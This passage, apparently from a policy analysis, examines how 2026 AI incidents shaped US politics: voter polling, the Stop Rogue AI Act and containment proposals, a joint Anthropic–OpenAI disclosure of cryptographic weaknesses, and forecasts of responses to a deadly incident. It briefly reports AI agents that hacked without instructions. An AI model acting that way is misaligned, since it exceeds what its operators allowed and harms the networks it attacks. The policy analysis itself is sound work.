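Voters also had other reasons to be unhappy with AI companies. AFP attributes the changed mood in Washington partly to fears about jobs, which it says "gained force" from the incidents. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that data centres had become an issue in the election campaigns because of electricity bills and pressure on water and land. In November, voters approved more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

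The polls don't separate these concerns. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters could have given that answer because they were angry about electricity bills, afraid of extinction or in favour of more data centres. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". That question is closer to catastrophic risk, but respondents might have been thinking of jobs, schools or fake videos. To estimate the effect of the July incident, one would need answers to the same question from June, and preferably to another about which dangers people had in mind.

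The incident's influence is easier to see in the content of the proposals. Kelley reports that it prompted Representative Subramanyam to request containment rules, and the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it when they announced their bill on 9 September. Before July, federal officials worried mostly about people using AI to hack. Afterwards, more of the proposals dealt with AI agents that hack without instructions. So the incident probably changed what legislators wanted to regulate more than whether they wanted to regulate.

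But Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks, and OpenAI had more of its own, so nobody can say how much of the response each one caused.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They had told the US government first, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. No one has disclosed an attack that used the weaknesses, but the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

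Security agencies had already reacted. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real. The agencies could act quickly because the replacement standards already existed and adopting them required no new law.

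It is too early to know how legislators will respond, but there are reasons to expect that they will face less pressure than in July. The discovery has no victim, and the details are secret. Officials also learned of it before the public did, whereas Birkland expects the most political attention when both find out at once. The obvious remedy, replacing old encryption, puts duties on banks, hospitals and software companies but not on AI developers. An AI incident can therefore lead to an energetic response that doesn't tighten AI law.

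The discovery could still strengthen the case for overseeing internal models, since unreleased models made it. In this case the companies warned the government voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws mostly address incidents and risks, and it is unclear whether a dangerous mathematical discovery made safely during a test would count as an incident under any of them.

### Expectations for a deadly incident

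The lack of a federal law after July is weak evidence that Congress would also do nothing after a disaster. In a made-up example, a forecaster is 50 percent confident that Congress is responsive, meaning that it would pass a strong law within a year of a deadly AI incident. A responsive Congress would have only a 20 percent chance of passing a law within five months of an incident that hurt nobody, and an unresponsive one would have a 2 percent chance. Seeing no law should therefore lower the forecaster's confidence that Congress is responsive to about 45 percent.

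The events are better evidence of the form a response would take. After a deadly incident, the president and existing agencies would probably act first, perhaps within days, as the government did in June. Congress would probably start from the bills it already has, which should shorten the delay because they are much further along than they were in early 2026. If the incident happened in the spring of 2027, legislators would be in Washington, with no election for well over a year. Trump's veto would remain an obstacle, although deaths would make it harder to call the danger a hoax.

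All the incidents of 2026 caused little or no physical harm, so they give no basis for estimating how much stronger the response would be if an incident killed a hundred people, let alone a hundred thousand. In the historical cases, the number of deaths was a poor guide to the strength of the new rules.

The response would also depend on the cause. In July the public learned within ten days of the attack which company's models were responsible, and the company admitted it. If a terrorist used a downloaded Chinese model to help make a virus, investigators might take months to discover the model's role, and the existing American bills would not bind its developer. Congress might respond with export controls, limits on open-weight models or DNA screening. A forecaster should therefore estimate the response separately for each pathway rather than apply one figure from the Hugging Face incident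 to all of them.
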